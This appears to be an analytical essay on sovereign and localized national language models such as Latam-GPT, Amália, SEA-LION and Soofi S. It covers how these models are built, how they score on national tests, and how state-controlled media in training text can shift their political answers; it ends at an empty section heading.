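# Sovereign and localized AI models as a middle path on value alignment

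## National models and the problem they are meant to solve

A sovereign AI model is a language model built mainly by domestic institutions on locally chosen data and presented as a national alternative to foreign systems. A localized model is an existing model, often a foreign one, adapted to a country's language, norms or laws. The term "national variants" covers both, and Singapore, Taiwan, Chile, Portugal and Germany all have projects of one kind or the other. Governments back many of these projects, usually for several reasons. They want to keep a language in use in software, depend less on American or Chinese suppliers, and have AI systems whose answers reflect local values. The last reason connects national variants to value alignment, which means making an AI system act in line with a chosen set of human values or intentions.

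Someone has to choose a model's values, and both obvious candidates have serious drawbacks. The first is the developer, which would decide once, for users in every country, what its model refuses and what it treats as settled. Ordinary training pushes models towards a single set of values even where nobody intends it, because developers collect human ratings of a model's answers and train it towards the answers that people prefer on average. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, object that this treats disagreement between people as noise. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) similarly argues that pooled preferences may encode a single consensus value system. The resulting values also don't represent the middle of world opinion. Sorensen and colleagues cite several studies in which language models leaned male, white, American, liberal and wealthy in perspective.

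Another option is to let each user choose the model's values. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) calls such a model a "steerable container" for values and refers to user sovereignty. This approach avoids imposing anyone's outlook on users, but it also gives them no shared standard. Neighbours who disagree about an election can each get the same system to repeat their own opinion, and a user can also get it to express contempt for a minority.

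The middle path holds that a country or region should set the values its models follow on questions where societies reasonably differ, within limits common to all models. Neighbours in Lisbon would then share a standard instead of each choosing their own, and a company in San Francisco would not set it. This requires a body with the right to speak for the country's values, and someone to set and enforce the common limits. Sorensen and colleagues also want customization within guardrails, but they admit that any choice of which perspectives to allow risks being subjective or arbitrary.

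Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* describes a small version of the arrangement. Latam-GPT, a Chilean-led model for all of Latin America, provides a shared base that each country can tune to its own priorities, such as Argentine legal documents, Colombian health records or Mexican curricula. These examples are mostly tasks, though, and a country can want a model trained on its laws without wanting one that reflects its moral values.

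### Where values enter a model

Developers make a language model in stages, and a country can intervene at each one. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. After each batch of predictions, the training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Some events, customs and assumptions appear in the text constantly and others hardly ever, and this imbalance shapes the model's values without anyone writing them in. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim et al., 2025) puts the English share of the training data for GPT-3 and Llama 3, two American models, at roughly 92 to 95 percent.

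At the launch of Latam-GPT, President Gabriel Boric of Chile compared the wealth of information available on the siege of Calais with the thin coverage of the siege of Chillán, a key battle of Chilean independence (Euronews, 2026). Gaps like this can become political. Chavez (2024), in *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World*, recounts that in 2023 Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, released a trial model for traditional Chinese text. Asked about National Day, it answered 1 October, which is China's national day, not Taiwan's. Training data from China probably made such mistakes more likely.

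Post-training is the later stage in which developers shape how the model answers. They show it questions with good answers, pairs of answers with the better one marked, or written principles, and adjust the parameters again. Refusals and the handling of disputed subjects mostly come from this stage. When the model is put to use, the operator, perhaps a school system or a phone company, writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message and that the user usually never sees. The operator may also add filters that block certain questions or answers. Prompts and filters are forms of run-time steering, which changes the answers without changing the parameters. A compliance layer is the set of prompts, filters and notices that an operator uses to make a model follow the rules of a particular jurisdiction.

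Amália, Portugal's national model, is a good example partly because so little of its training data is local. *AMALIA Technical Report* (Simplício, Vinagre and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was built. The team took EuroLLM-9B, an open model for European languages, and changed the last phase of its pretraining. They copied 195 terabytes of raw files from Arquivo.pt, the Portuguese web archive, and removed personal data, duplicates, poor text and pages from Brazilian addresses. The remaining 5.8 billion tokens made up a little over 5 percent of a training mixture of about 107 billion.

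Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The team used Google's Gemma 3 to write Portuguese answers because it considered Gemma the best open model for European Portuguese. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek produced English safety examples, and a classifier from Alibaba's Qwen family picked out the unsafe or controversial prompts in another set. A Portuguese linguist wrote 200 entries by hand. The team then did preference training on 478,000 pairs of answers, using direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the better answer in each pair relative to the worse one. For part of this set, the fine-tuned Amália generated 32 answers to each prompt, and an automatic scorer picked the best and the worst. The team also added a safety data set for the Portuguese cultural context.

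A model that Portugal presents as its own took many of its examples of good and safe answers from American and Chinese systems. How much of those systems' leanings carried over is hard to tell from the training recipe, and some answers, such as a refusal to explain bomb-making, probably look much the same in any language. Still, the builder's nationality is weak evidence of where a model's values came from.

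The stages also differ greatly in how much computing they require. According to Simplício and colleagues, the pretraining phase took 80 hours on 256 Nvidia H100 chips, fine-tuning took 76 hours on 64 chips, and preference training took 12 hours on 64. Preference training, where judgments of better and worse enter most directly, therefore used less than 4 percent as many chip-hours as the pretraining phase, and that excludes the computing EuroLLM's developers had already done. A system prompt requires almost no computing. The team also trained Amália on examples whose system prompts substantially change a model's behaviour, so that it would follow such instructions more closely. This helps any operator who later wants Amália to behave differently.

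### Three kinds of pluralism

Much of the research on models for people with different values uses terms proposed by Sorensen and colleagues, who distinguish three ways a model can be pluralistic. The question of whether grown children should pay for their parents' care in old age can illustrate the difference. Suppose that in some country 60 percent of adults say yes, 30 percent say the state should pay, and 10 percent say it depends on the family.

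An Overton pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. It sets out the cases for family duty, public care and deciding by circumstances, without picking one. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. Top-down restrictions, such as those for safety, may narrow the set. If a developer sets the range badly, the model's answers will have false balance.

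A steerably pluralistic model answers a question faithfully from whatever perspective it is given. For example, if the question is whether adult children should pay for their elderly parents' care, a model instructed to use Confucian family ethics answers yes and explains filial duty, while one instructed to answer as a Nordic social democrat responds that taxes should pay. Formally, the model receives a question *x* and an attribute *a*, and its response must be consistent with *a* or follow from it. The attribute can be a single value, a school of thought or a group of people with a shared culture. Very broad attributes invite stereotyping, since members of a culture often disagree.

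A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If researchers ask it the question a thousand times, about 600 replies say yes, 300 name the state and 100 say that it depends, though any one user sees only one reply. This suits simulated opinion surveys better than advice. The model also reproduces harmful opinions as often as people in that population hold them, unless the developer screens them out. Sorensen and colleagues ask whose distribution a general model like ChatGPT should match. The developer of a national model can at least answer that it should match the nation's population.

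The middle path comes closest to steerable pluralism, except that the country fixes the perspective in advance and the user cannot easily change it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes both cultural alignment and personalization to a single user as steerable pluralism. That seems technically right, because the same methods can serve a nation, a ministry or one person. The middle path differs in who writes the value target, the description of values that a model is tuned or steered towards. A developer might also draw on the other two kinds of pluralism, either by taking the value target from a national survey, as in the distributional kind, or by fitting the Overton window to the local range of debate and taking no side within it.

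### What counts as a sovereign model

No agreed definition of a sovereign model exists. Chae and colleagues, a group at Seoul National University, went through academic papers, policy reports, industry memos and interviews to see how people use the term, and settled on a working definition with three parts:

1. Domestic companies or institutions are the main developers, typically in step with a national AI agenda or with public funding.
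2. The training data come from local sources, or the developers selected them to reflect the country's languages, culture and values.
3. The people behind the model present it, openly or by implication, as a national alternative to the dominant and mostly English-centred models.

The definition covers who made the model, what they made it from, and how they present it. It does not require the model to be more accurate about the country, and Chae and colleagues found in their own tests that domestic origin alone does not guarantee this. The model also need not be built from scratch, since Chae and colleagues count Thailand's Typhoon and a Nordic model from AI Sweden as sovereign, although both derive from Meta's Llama 3.

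A country can build its own model or adapt a foreign one, and the distinction is still useful. In Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia's AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models*, David Lam writes that adapting an open model takes less data, computing power and staff. Building from scratch costs far more, but it protects the country if a foreign developer changes the terms of its model. Lam's example is Malaysia's ILMU, from the conglomerate YTL and Universiti Malaya. A team that adapts a base model also starts with whatever values the original developer put in, and often cannot inspect the original training data. A third route, which fits the definition badly, is to present a model that a foreign developer built. Gordon (2026), in *'Sovereign AI' is really about having a choice*, reports that Humain, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, did this in September 2026 with an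 Arabic-language model built by the Chinese developer MiniMax.

The team behind SEA-LION, Singapore's family of models for Southeast Asian languages, trained the first version from scratch, then built the second on Llama 3 and the third on Google's Gemma 2, according to Chavez. Ho (2026) reported in *Alibaba and Huawei muscle into Singapore's AI market* that by July 2026 the team had replaced Llama with Alibaba's Qwen. The project began from a "strategic need to develop sovereign capabilities", but it has since relied on base models from American companies and now from a Chinese one.

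Latam-GPT is an adaptation too, although several news reports described it as built entirely in the region. Vladimir Araujo points out in *Local Knowledge at a Price* that the data collection and training were done in the region, but the model started from Meta's parameters. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026) identifies the base model as Llama 3.1 70B, further pretrained on 300 billion tokens of Spanish, English and Portuguese. CENIA, Chile's national AI centre, presented Latam-GPT on 10 February 2026 as a remedy for US-centric bias, according to Dawn's *Chile launches Latam-GPT* (2026). The parameters were released on 1 June. The project runs on Microsoft's cloud, and TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026) reported in October that Microsoft would contribute $250,000 in cloud credits until February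 2027. According to Euronews, Alejandro Barros of the University of Chile has warned that the model has no chance of competing with the large global ones.

Germany's Soofi S is the clearest recent example of a domestically built model. *AI made in Germany* (Ermisch, 2026) describes a consortium of six research institutes and two start-ups that began training the model in Munich in March 2026, on 27 trillion tokens, and announced it in mid-June. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters and run or alter them, and the consortium also publishes the training data. Portugal's government launched its model, Amália, on 1 July. *Governo lança Amália, modelo linguagem aberto de IA para "soberania digital"* (Amado, 2026) put its funding at 5.5 million euros from the national recovery plan, with another 1.5 million for a second phase until 2027.

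| Model | Builder | Base model | Stated purpose | Date and latest known state | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION | AI Singapore, with government funding | First version from scratch; then Llama 3 and Gemma 2; now Qwen | Southeast Asian languages; sovereign capability | Launched December 2023; on Qwen by July 2026 | Chavez; Fulcrum; Ho |
| TAIDE | Taiwanese government project | Llama 2, then Llama 3 | A domestic alternative to Chinese chatbots, closer to Taiwanese culture and facts | Launched 2023; on Llama 3 by November 2024 | Chavez |
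| Latam-GPT | CENIA (Chile), with about 60 institutions in 15 countries | Llama 3.1 70B | Regional knowledge; less US-centric bias | Launched February 2026; open weights since June 2026 | Araujo; TeleSemana |
| Amália | Portuguese universities and research institutes | EuroLLM-9B | European Portuguese; digital sovereignty | Launched July 2026; second phase until 2027 | Simplício and colleagues; Amado |
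| Soofi S | German consortium of six institutes and two start-ups | None: a new model | German-language uses; less dependence on US providers | Announced June 2026; open weights and data | Ermisch |

### Who wants national models, and why

Governments talk about values but seem to worry more about dependence. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo that draws on a June 2026 workshop with the Carnegie Endowment, names two main drivers, the wish to manage dependence on foreign firms and extraction by them, and the wish for AI that suits local contexts. That month the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model, and companies outside the United States lost it overnight. Jörg Bienert, who coordinates the Soofi project, told Ermisch that this had been a wake-up call. According to the memo, people abroad mostly took the episode as proof that Washington holds a "kill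 switch". Xun (2026) reported for the news agency Xinhua, in *葡萄牙发布国家人工智能大模型"阿马利娅"*, that Portugal's prime minister, Luís Montenegro, made a milder version of the argument when he launched Amália, saying that Europe still relies heavily on foreign technology, above all American.

Gordon found that sovereignty is meant to protect data in Europe, local industry in the Middle East and much of Asia, and continued access in smaller economies. None of these aims settles whose morals a model should follow. A country that fears being cut off, for example, needs a model that will keep running, whatever its values. But culture is also a real motive. The Bangkok Declaration, which delegates from over 100 countries adopted in February 2026, links national control of model creation to models that reflect a nation's "languages, cultures, and values", as Fulcrum reports. The developers of SEA-LION have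 complained of a "West Coast American bias" in American models, according to Chavez. The other half of the middle path, limits common to all, has fewer supporters. Stanford FSI notes that large shared dangers such as cyberattacks or rogue AI agents have not been central to the sovereignty debate.

Firms that sell AI sovereignty have a commercial interest in promoting the idea, and they sell different things under the name. Chae and colleagues quote Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, telling governments that a sovereign AI "codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history". Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, report that such customers bring in roughly $30 billion, or 14 percent, of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia offers chips, training software and open-weight models that a country can own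 and run itself. OpenAI offers adapted access to models that the country can neither inspect nor retrain, and Meinhardt and colleagues counted 18 partnerships under its OpenAI for Countries programme by June 2026. OpenAI presents the programme as democratic AI against authoritarian AI, yet the first major partner for its data-centre project Stargate was the United Arab Emirates, which the monitoring group Freedom House rates "not free". OpenAI says that working with non-democratic governments can help them become more liberal. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that these offers give countries real control over some things, especially data storage, while deepening their reliance on the seller.

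Western researchers of pluralism have different reasons to support national models. Sorensen and colleagues argue that a model too rigid to depart from its default outlook is of little use to people who do not share it, that exposure to different ideas improves deliberation, and that unfairness grows when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. They add that many societies value the acceptance of competing values for its own sake. These arguments would equally support a model for a religious minority or a trade union, so these researchers' support for national models depends on whether such models represent the people of the country.

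Chinese officials start from the principle of non-interference. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which the Chinese government published in October 2023, calls for those who supply AI to other countries to respect those countries' sovereignty and obey their laws, and it opposes using AI to interfere in another state's social system. Chinese researchers who agree say a model should respect the national conditions of the place where it operates, including its laws and social norms. On that view, China's requirement that chatbots adhere to "core socialist" values, which Chavez gives as one reason for Taiwan's TAIDE, is China's own choice, and other countries are free to make theirs. The Western pluralists would accept some of this, but Sorensen and colleagues are concerned with respecting differences among people, while the Chinese position concerns differences among states.

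Human-rights critics answer that rights belong to individuals and protect them above all from their own governments, so a state cannot justify restricting speech or belief by calling its preferences national values. If a government silences part of its population, a model tuned to the official account of the nation leaves out the people the common limits were supposed to protect.

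## Training a model on local text

A country that wants a model to reflect its own language and outlook can begin with the model's training text. Its developers can train a model from scratch, continue pretraining an existing one on local text, or fine-tune an existing one on a much smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning costs the least but leaves nearly all of the existing model in place. Developers who want to keep nothing of anyone else's model have to train from scratch, which costs by far the most.

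### Three routes

The computing that a pretraining run needs follows a simple rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to predict the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. In the talk *Latam GPT*, Florez (2026), head of pretraining at the Chilean-led project, applied this rule to a model with 70 billion parameters. Training it from scratch on 2 trillion tokens would take 8.4 × 10²³ operations, which Florez estimated would cost $1.2 million and take 39 days on 128 Nvidia H200 chips. Continuing the pretraining of an existing model on 300 billion tokens would take 15 percent as many operations, last six days and cost $360,000. The durations are optimistic because they are based on each chip performing about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second without pause, which is close to its theoretical maximum. Real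 runs reach only a fraction of that speed.

Two trillion tokens is also a small amount for training a new model of this size. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion, so training a Latin American model from scratch on that much text would take fifty times as much compute as the continued training run.

A team that trains from scratch starts with random parameters and chooses all the training data. It can also design its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, which helps with languages that an English-based tokenizer breaks into many small fragments. Switzerland has a multilingual model trained this way, which Brookings treats as proof that the approach is feasible for a country with sustained public money and strong coordination. *Language, Language Models, and What We're Talking About* (2026) cites Italy's Minerva models, also trained from scratch. The parameters of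 such a model retain none of a foreign developer's choices, but the training text can still carry a foreign outlook. Chae and colleagues cite 2024 work by Naous and others in which models trained only on Arabic text still showed Western biases.

Latam-GPT took the cheaper route and continued the pretraining of Llama 3.1 70B on text with a large Latin American share. The team had to select that text deliberately, Florez explains, because Latin American names, places and dialect words are rare in general web crawls. A few words make up most of what people write in any language, so a model gets little practice at predicting the rare ones. The team planned to use 240 billion tokens of general text and then 60 billion of higher-quality text and question-and-answer material, together about 2 percent of the amount Meta had already used.

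Training on new text can overwrite what a model learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In the Latam-GPT team's tests, the model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell from 73 to 63 percent. The team then tried smaller adjustments at each training step and mixed science and mathematics text back in. Any team that trains an existing model on local text faces the same trade-off, because small adjustments preserve the base model's general ability but probably also its outlook. The new model also keeps the base model's architecture and, usually, its tokenizer.

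Developers who only fine-tune a model skip training on the large body of local text and instead train it on example questions and answers, typically thousands or hundreds of thousands of them. They can adjust every parameter or use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains small additions to them. For example, if one layer contains a 5,000 by 5,000 table of parameters, LoRA adds to it the product of two thin tables, one 5,000 by 32 and the other 32 by 5,000. Training then changes only the 320,000 numbers in the thin tables, rather than the 25 million in the original.

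Brookings imagines additions of this kind for Argentine slang or for PIX, Brazil's payment system, each of which would take days instead of months. Even the more thorough fine-tuning of Portugal's Amália took only about a quarter as many chip-hours as its continued pretraining. Fine-tuning can change a model's tone, its refusals and the language it answers in, and developers also use it to align a model with chosen values. It usually adds few facts, so the model's knowledge of the country still comes mostly from the base developer's training text.

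### What the Latam-GPT team released

In November 2025 Brookings expected LatamGPT to have about 50 billion parameters and a corpus that included indigenous languages such as Quechua, Guaraní and Mapudungun. The version released on 1 June 2026 has 70 billion parameters (Featherless AI, *Llama 3.1 70B LatamGPT SFT 1.0*, 2026). According to a copy of the team's model card on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the regional corpus contains about 297 billion tokens, was collected with more than 75 institutions and covers 20 countries. Indigenous peoples are one of the corpus's topics, but the model officially supports only Spanish, Portuguese and English.

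Florez's slides listed preference training, with the method the Amália team used, as a third stage after continued pretraining and fine-tuning. The model card for version 1.0 lists only the first two stages, and the fine-tuning examples were meant to improve conversation, usefulness and instruction following. The team therefore added regional knowledge to Llama, but there is little sign that it tuned the model to regional values. The card leaves filters and usage limits to whoever builds a product on the model.

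Latam-GPT is only partly open so far. Anyone can download the parameters under Meta's Llama licence, though running them takes about 140 gigabytes of chip memory. The team promised to publish the corpus, a catalogue of its sources and a technical report "soon". By July 2026 the project's own page offered the main model, with about 900 downloads, and a small model for scoring text. TeleSemana points out that the October agreement with Microsoft does not specify the terms on which others may modify or reuse the model. Still, the project does not look wasteful. When it launched in February, SpaceDaily put its development cost at $550,000, mostly from the Development Bank of Latin America and CENIA's own funds.

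### Whether national models know their countries better

Supporters of national models often assume that a model trained in a country will know that country best. Chae and colleagues tested this in 2025 with ten models and questions in English, French, Chinese, Korean, Thai and Norwegian. Eight of the models were sovereign by the group's definition, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 8B were the American baselines. The researchers assembled between 100 and 227 multiple-choice questions for each country from sources such as naturalization tests, school exams and civil service exams. In one Korean question, the model had to pick which of four festivals was not among the major holidays of the Joseon dynasty. Each model answered every set five times, and the researchers averaged the results.

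They also had 15 native speakers rate longer answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. In one task the models gave advice about local situations, such as how a business traveller in Thailand can avoid improper physical contact. In another they continued a passage from a well-known novel, for example Mo Yan's *Red Sorghum Clan*. The rating criteria included fluency, relevance and fit with local norms.

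The table compares each national model with GPT-4o on cultural fit in the advice task, using ratings reported by Chae and colleagues. AI Sweden's model covers several Nordic languages, and the researchers tested it on Norwegian.

| Model | Questions about | Exam score (%) | GPT-4o exam score (%) | Cultural fit (1–5) | GPT-4o cultural fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B (Alibaba) | China | 85.3 | 81.7 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
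| Qwen2-7B (Alibaba) | China | 85.3 | 81.7 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| Mistral-123B (Mistral AI) | France | 95.2 | 98.1 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Ministral-8B (Mistral AI) | France | 86.7 | 98.1 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| HyperClovaX (Naver) | Korea | 71.7 | 87.6 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Exaone3-7.8B (LG) | Korea | 44.8 | 87.6 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Typhoon-Llama3-8B (SCBX) | Thailand | 45.8 | 72.7 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Nordic-Llama3-8B (AI Sweden) | Norway | 61.4 | 95.1 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

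Only Alibaba's models beat GPT-4o on their home country's exam, and the raters still preferred GPT-4o's advice to theirs. HyperClovaX, one of Korea's best-known models, trailed GPT-4o by 16 points. Some of these differences reflect general ability more than local knowledge. Several of the national models are small, the question sets include some mathematics and science, and GPT-4o may have been trained on some of these public exam questions.

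Comparing an adapted model with its own base gives a cleaner test of what local text adds. Typhoon and the Nordic model both started from Llama 3 8B. Typhoon answered 45.8 percent of the Thai questions correctly, compared with 47.1 percent for Llama. On the Norwegian questions, the Nordic model scored 61.4 percent and Llama 62.4. Neither model showed a gain in exam knowledge of its home region on this test. The Nordic model also scored only 22.8 percent on the Korean questions, down from Llama's 37.9 and about the level of guessing, which looks like forgetting. Typhoon did get much better at writing Thai. Raters in the advice task gave it 3.0 for fluency, compared with 1.0 for Llama.

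HyperClovaX also did better with the novel than with the exam, scoring 4.7 for cultural fit in Korean against GPT-4o's 4.3. There were 15 raters across six languages, so one person's taste could easily explain the gap. Typhoon and the Nordic model complied with harmful requests about two to three times as often as the Llama model they were based on.

All of these models date from 2024, and evaluations of newer ones are scarce. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*, from March 2026, tested a range of models on Latin American culture. PatagonIA, a model specialized in Chilean Spanish, did no better than mid-sized general models such as GPT-4.1-mini, and larger models mostly scored higher. The general models scored higher on Spain than on Latin America, which is the gap Latam-GPT is supposed to close, but the gap was much narrower in the larger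 model. Tested in Spanish, the small Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.0 percent on Spain and 69.2 on Latin America, while the much larger Mistral-large scored 87.6 and 85.4. The results table lists Latam-GPT but gives no scores for it. According to Florez, Latam-GPT's team has built two tests of its own, one with 200,000 questions and answers generated from the Wikidata database and one with 2,000 drawn from six months of chats with Latin American users.

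Other cases are more encouraging. Bondarenko, Lushnei and colleagues (2025) report in *Sovereign Large Language Models* that Bulgaria's BgGPT had some of the best results on Bulgarian school exams in December 2024, in some cases ahead of ChatGPT. HiTZ's *Latxa Llama 3.1 70B Instruct v2* describes a version of Llama 3.1 trained further on Basque text. The model beat plain Llama by a large margin on Basque tests and came third in a public contest, behind Claude and GPT-4 but ahead of every other model of its size. Llama had presumably seen very little Basque. Local text probably helps most where the base model barely knows the language, and much less where a large general model already handles it well.

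### Knowing a culture and sharing its values

Even a perfect exam score would be little evidence of a model's values. A model can know that Thais regard some parts of the body as high and others as low, and advise a traveller accordingly, without taking any view of the custom. GPT-4o's 5.0 for cultural fit in Norwegian means that Norwegians found an American model's advice fitting, but the model might still disagree with most Norwegians about justice or family duty. To find out, researchers would have to ask it about such matters without telling it to answer as a Norwegian, and compare its answers with those of Norwegians. Latam-GPT's stated aims of better covering the region's expressions, references and contexts are also about knowledge.

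Text carries attitudes along with facts. Different newspapers may describe the same president as a reformer or a strongman, and a model trained to predict their sentences learns which description usually comes next. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* found that models' assessments of political figures differed by the developer's region and the language of the question. These two influences are hard to separate because a developer's location affects its training text, the languages it supports and its moderation rules. YandexGPT, for instance, supports only Russian and English, so Russian writing may well have more influence on it than on a model like Claude.

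### How official text reaches a model

In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the training text. They argue that when a government controls its press, it also shapes foreign companies' models, because those companies train on whatever text is on the web. Five of their six studies concern China, where they could identify 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought.

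They first searched for this material in CulturaX, an open collection of web text that developers use for training. A page counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of the articles. About 3.1 million of the Chinese-language pages, or 1.64 percent, matched. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ran from 3 to 24 percent depending on the keyword. When the researchers repeated the search with a similar amount of text from Chinese Wikipedia, they found a twelfth as many matches. Known government or news sites accounted for 12 percent of the matching pages, so a developer who blocked official sites would keep most of the official text, because other sites had copied it.

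Commercial developers might have filtered such text out, so the researchers tested whether commercial models had memorized it. They gave each model the first ten words of each of 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and checked how closely its continuation matched the rest. The GPT and Claude models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. This is good evidence that the text was in the training data. But a model can memorize a slogan without adopting it, so neither of these studies shows an effect on the models' opinions.

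The causal evidence comes from an experiment with Llama 2 13B, a small open-weight model whose training data included almost no Chinese state media. The researchers continued its pretraining separately on scripted news, on other state-controlled news about similar topics, and on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then fine-tuned all the versions identically in English, so that only the added text differed. Each version answered 144 questions about China in Chinese, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the government than the original model's. For the version trained on 6,400 scripted articles, nearly 80 percent of answers were judged more favourable, compared with the near 50 percent expected if the training had no effect.

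All three kinds of text shifted the model's answers in the same direction, but the scripted news shifted them most. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model called it "an autocratic country". The version trained on ordinary web pages still called it an autocratic state, but the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called it democratic. The effect carried over to questions in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which share some written characters with Chinese. Answers in English also changed.

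Waight and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions about commercial models from this experiment. They used LoRA to save computing, and they added the state media at the end of training, when new text tends to have the most influence. But national variants are normally trained on local text last. The Latam-GPT and Amália teams both took a finished or nearly finished model and trained it further on text from their own country or region, so the experiment is closer to their work than to OpenAI's. A team that collects what its newspapers and ministries have published could shift a model's politics without meaning to. In a large mixed corpus, other writing would dilute the official text, so the shift would probably be smaller, but the experiment doesn't show how much smaller.

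The researchers could not alter the training text of commercial models, so they varied the language of the question. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and English, with the answers translated to hide the original language. For questions about China, they judged the Chinese-prompted answer more favourable to China in 75.3 percent of comparisons. For unrelated questions the figure was 52.8 percent, close to chance. When a language model did the judging, the figure for questions about China ranged from 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet to 88.2 percent for Claude Opus. Real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, taken from ChatGPT logs and Chinese question-and-answer sites, produced the same pattern.

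Only the language of the question changed, so it must have caused the difference in these answers. Attributing the difference to state media is an inference, because Chinese writing might be more favorable to China for other reasons, such as ordinary national pride, or the companies might have trained their models to answer differently in Chinese. The Llama experiment makes the state-media explanation more plausible but cannot confirm it for GPT-4o.

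The study of 37 countries other than China is purely correlational. The researchers chose countries that are home to at least 70 percent of the world's speakers of the national language, so that a single government has the most influence over what people write in it. They asked four commercial models 134 questions about each country, in English and in the national language. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its own language favoured the people in power. In the countries with the freest press, the national-language answers were about as favourable as the English ones, or slightly less so. The trend disappeared when the researchers asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so these languages do not simply make a model more favourable about every country. But countries with a controlled press differ from free ones in many other ways, and this comparison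 cannot rule all of them out as explanations.

Waight and colleagues expect the effect to be largest where an institution publishes a great deal, repeats its key phrases, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and mostly confined to one country. Many of the languages for which a national model is most useful meet that last condition. Spanish is much less exposed to the effect, since no single government controls most of what people write in it. Still, Florez names congresses, national libraries and universities among Latam-GPT's sources, and the corpus covers Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela. Until the team publishes the corpus, outsiders cannot search it for official text as Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX.

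### The same tests on newer models

The models used in the paper's audits have since been retired by their developers, so the authors repeated the audits in 2026 with newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Co-author Messing reports a correlation of −0.89 across 38 countries between press freedom and pro-government answers in the national language. This is a very strong correlation, but it does not establish causation. In *Model Audit*, all nine newer models gave answers more favourable to China when asked in Chinese than in English.

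The newer models also completed far more of the state-media phrases, as Messing had expected of larger models. Some of the increase may come from changes to the test. According to *Memorization Evidence*, the newer models were instructed to continue the text without comment and could give longer answers, while the older models' results came from the original setup.

Comparing a model's answers across languages can also miss a slant that appears in every language. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro had one of the smaller gaps between languages, with its Chinese answer winning about 59 percent of comparisons, because its English answers were already strongly favourable to China. In English, it described the country's political system as "whole-process people's democracy", a party slogan. In same-language comparisons between models, it was the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English.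 It also refused a third of the questions in *Cross-National Audit*, against 2.5 percent for GPT-5.5, and the paper left refused questions out of its scores.

Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports no evidence that governments were deliberately trying to influence models in the past, but predicts that they will try. McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, thinks they have already begun. Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, quotes her view that state-backed outlets imitate legitimate media, often mainly to plant false claims in AI models. Chinese standards require domestic developers to filter their training text, but the influence that Waight and colleagues describe reaches companies that no such rule covers. Those companies could hide the gap between languages by translating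 every question into English before the model answers it, but the official text would still be in the training data.

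## Tuning a model to a population's values

A model trained on local text picks up attitudes from it, whether or not anyone chose them. In post-training, developers choose target values and tune the model towards them. They can collect example answers and preferences from local people, or write principles and have a second model score answers against them. Either way, a fairly small number of people make the decisions.

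A project could hire only local raters and still leave most of the choices about a model's values to its engineers. For a question such as whether grown children should pay for their parents' care, someone first has to decide to include it in the training set. If the developer collects preferences, question writers choose the wording and the possible answers, raters mark the answer they prefer, and the developer decides how to handle disagreements, usually by averaging or majority vote. If the developer uses principles, the people who write them decide what a good answer should respect, and a judge, usually another language model, determines how they apply to the question.

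Some researchers have tried letting the public write principles for AI. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants voted on rules for a chatbot and could add their own for others to vote on. They could stop after voting on 40 rules. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) covers methods that derive principles from the reasons people give for their preferences. The researchers showed 51 people two of the resulting sets of principles and asked which they preferred personally and which they preferred for governing AI across the US population. Developers of a national model need an answer to the second question, since people may want a blunter or more permissive chatbot for themselves than they would choose for everyone.

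### The Swiss charter

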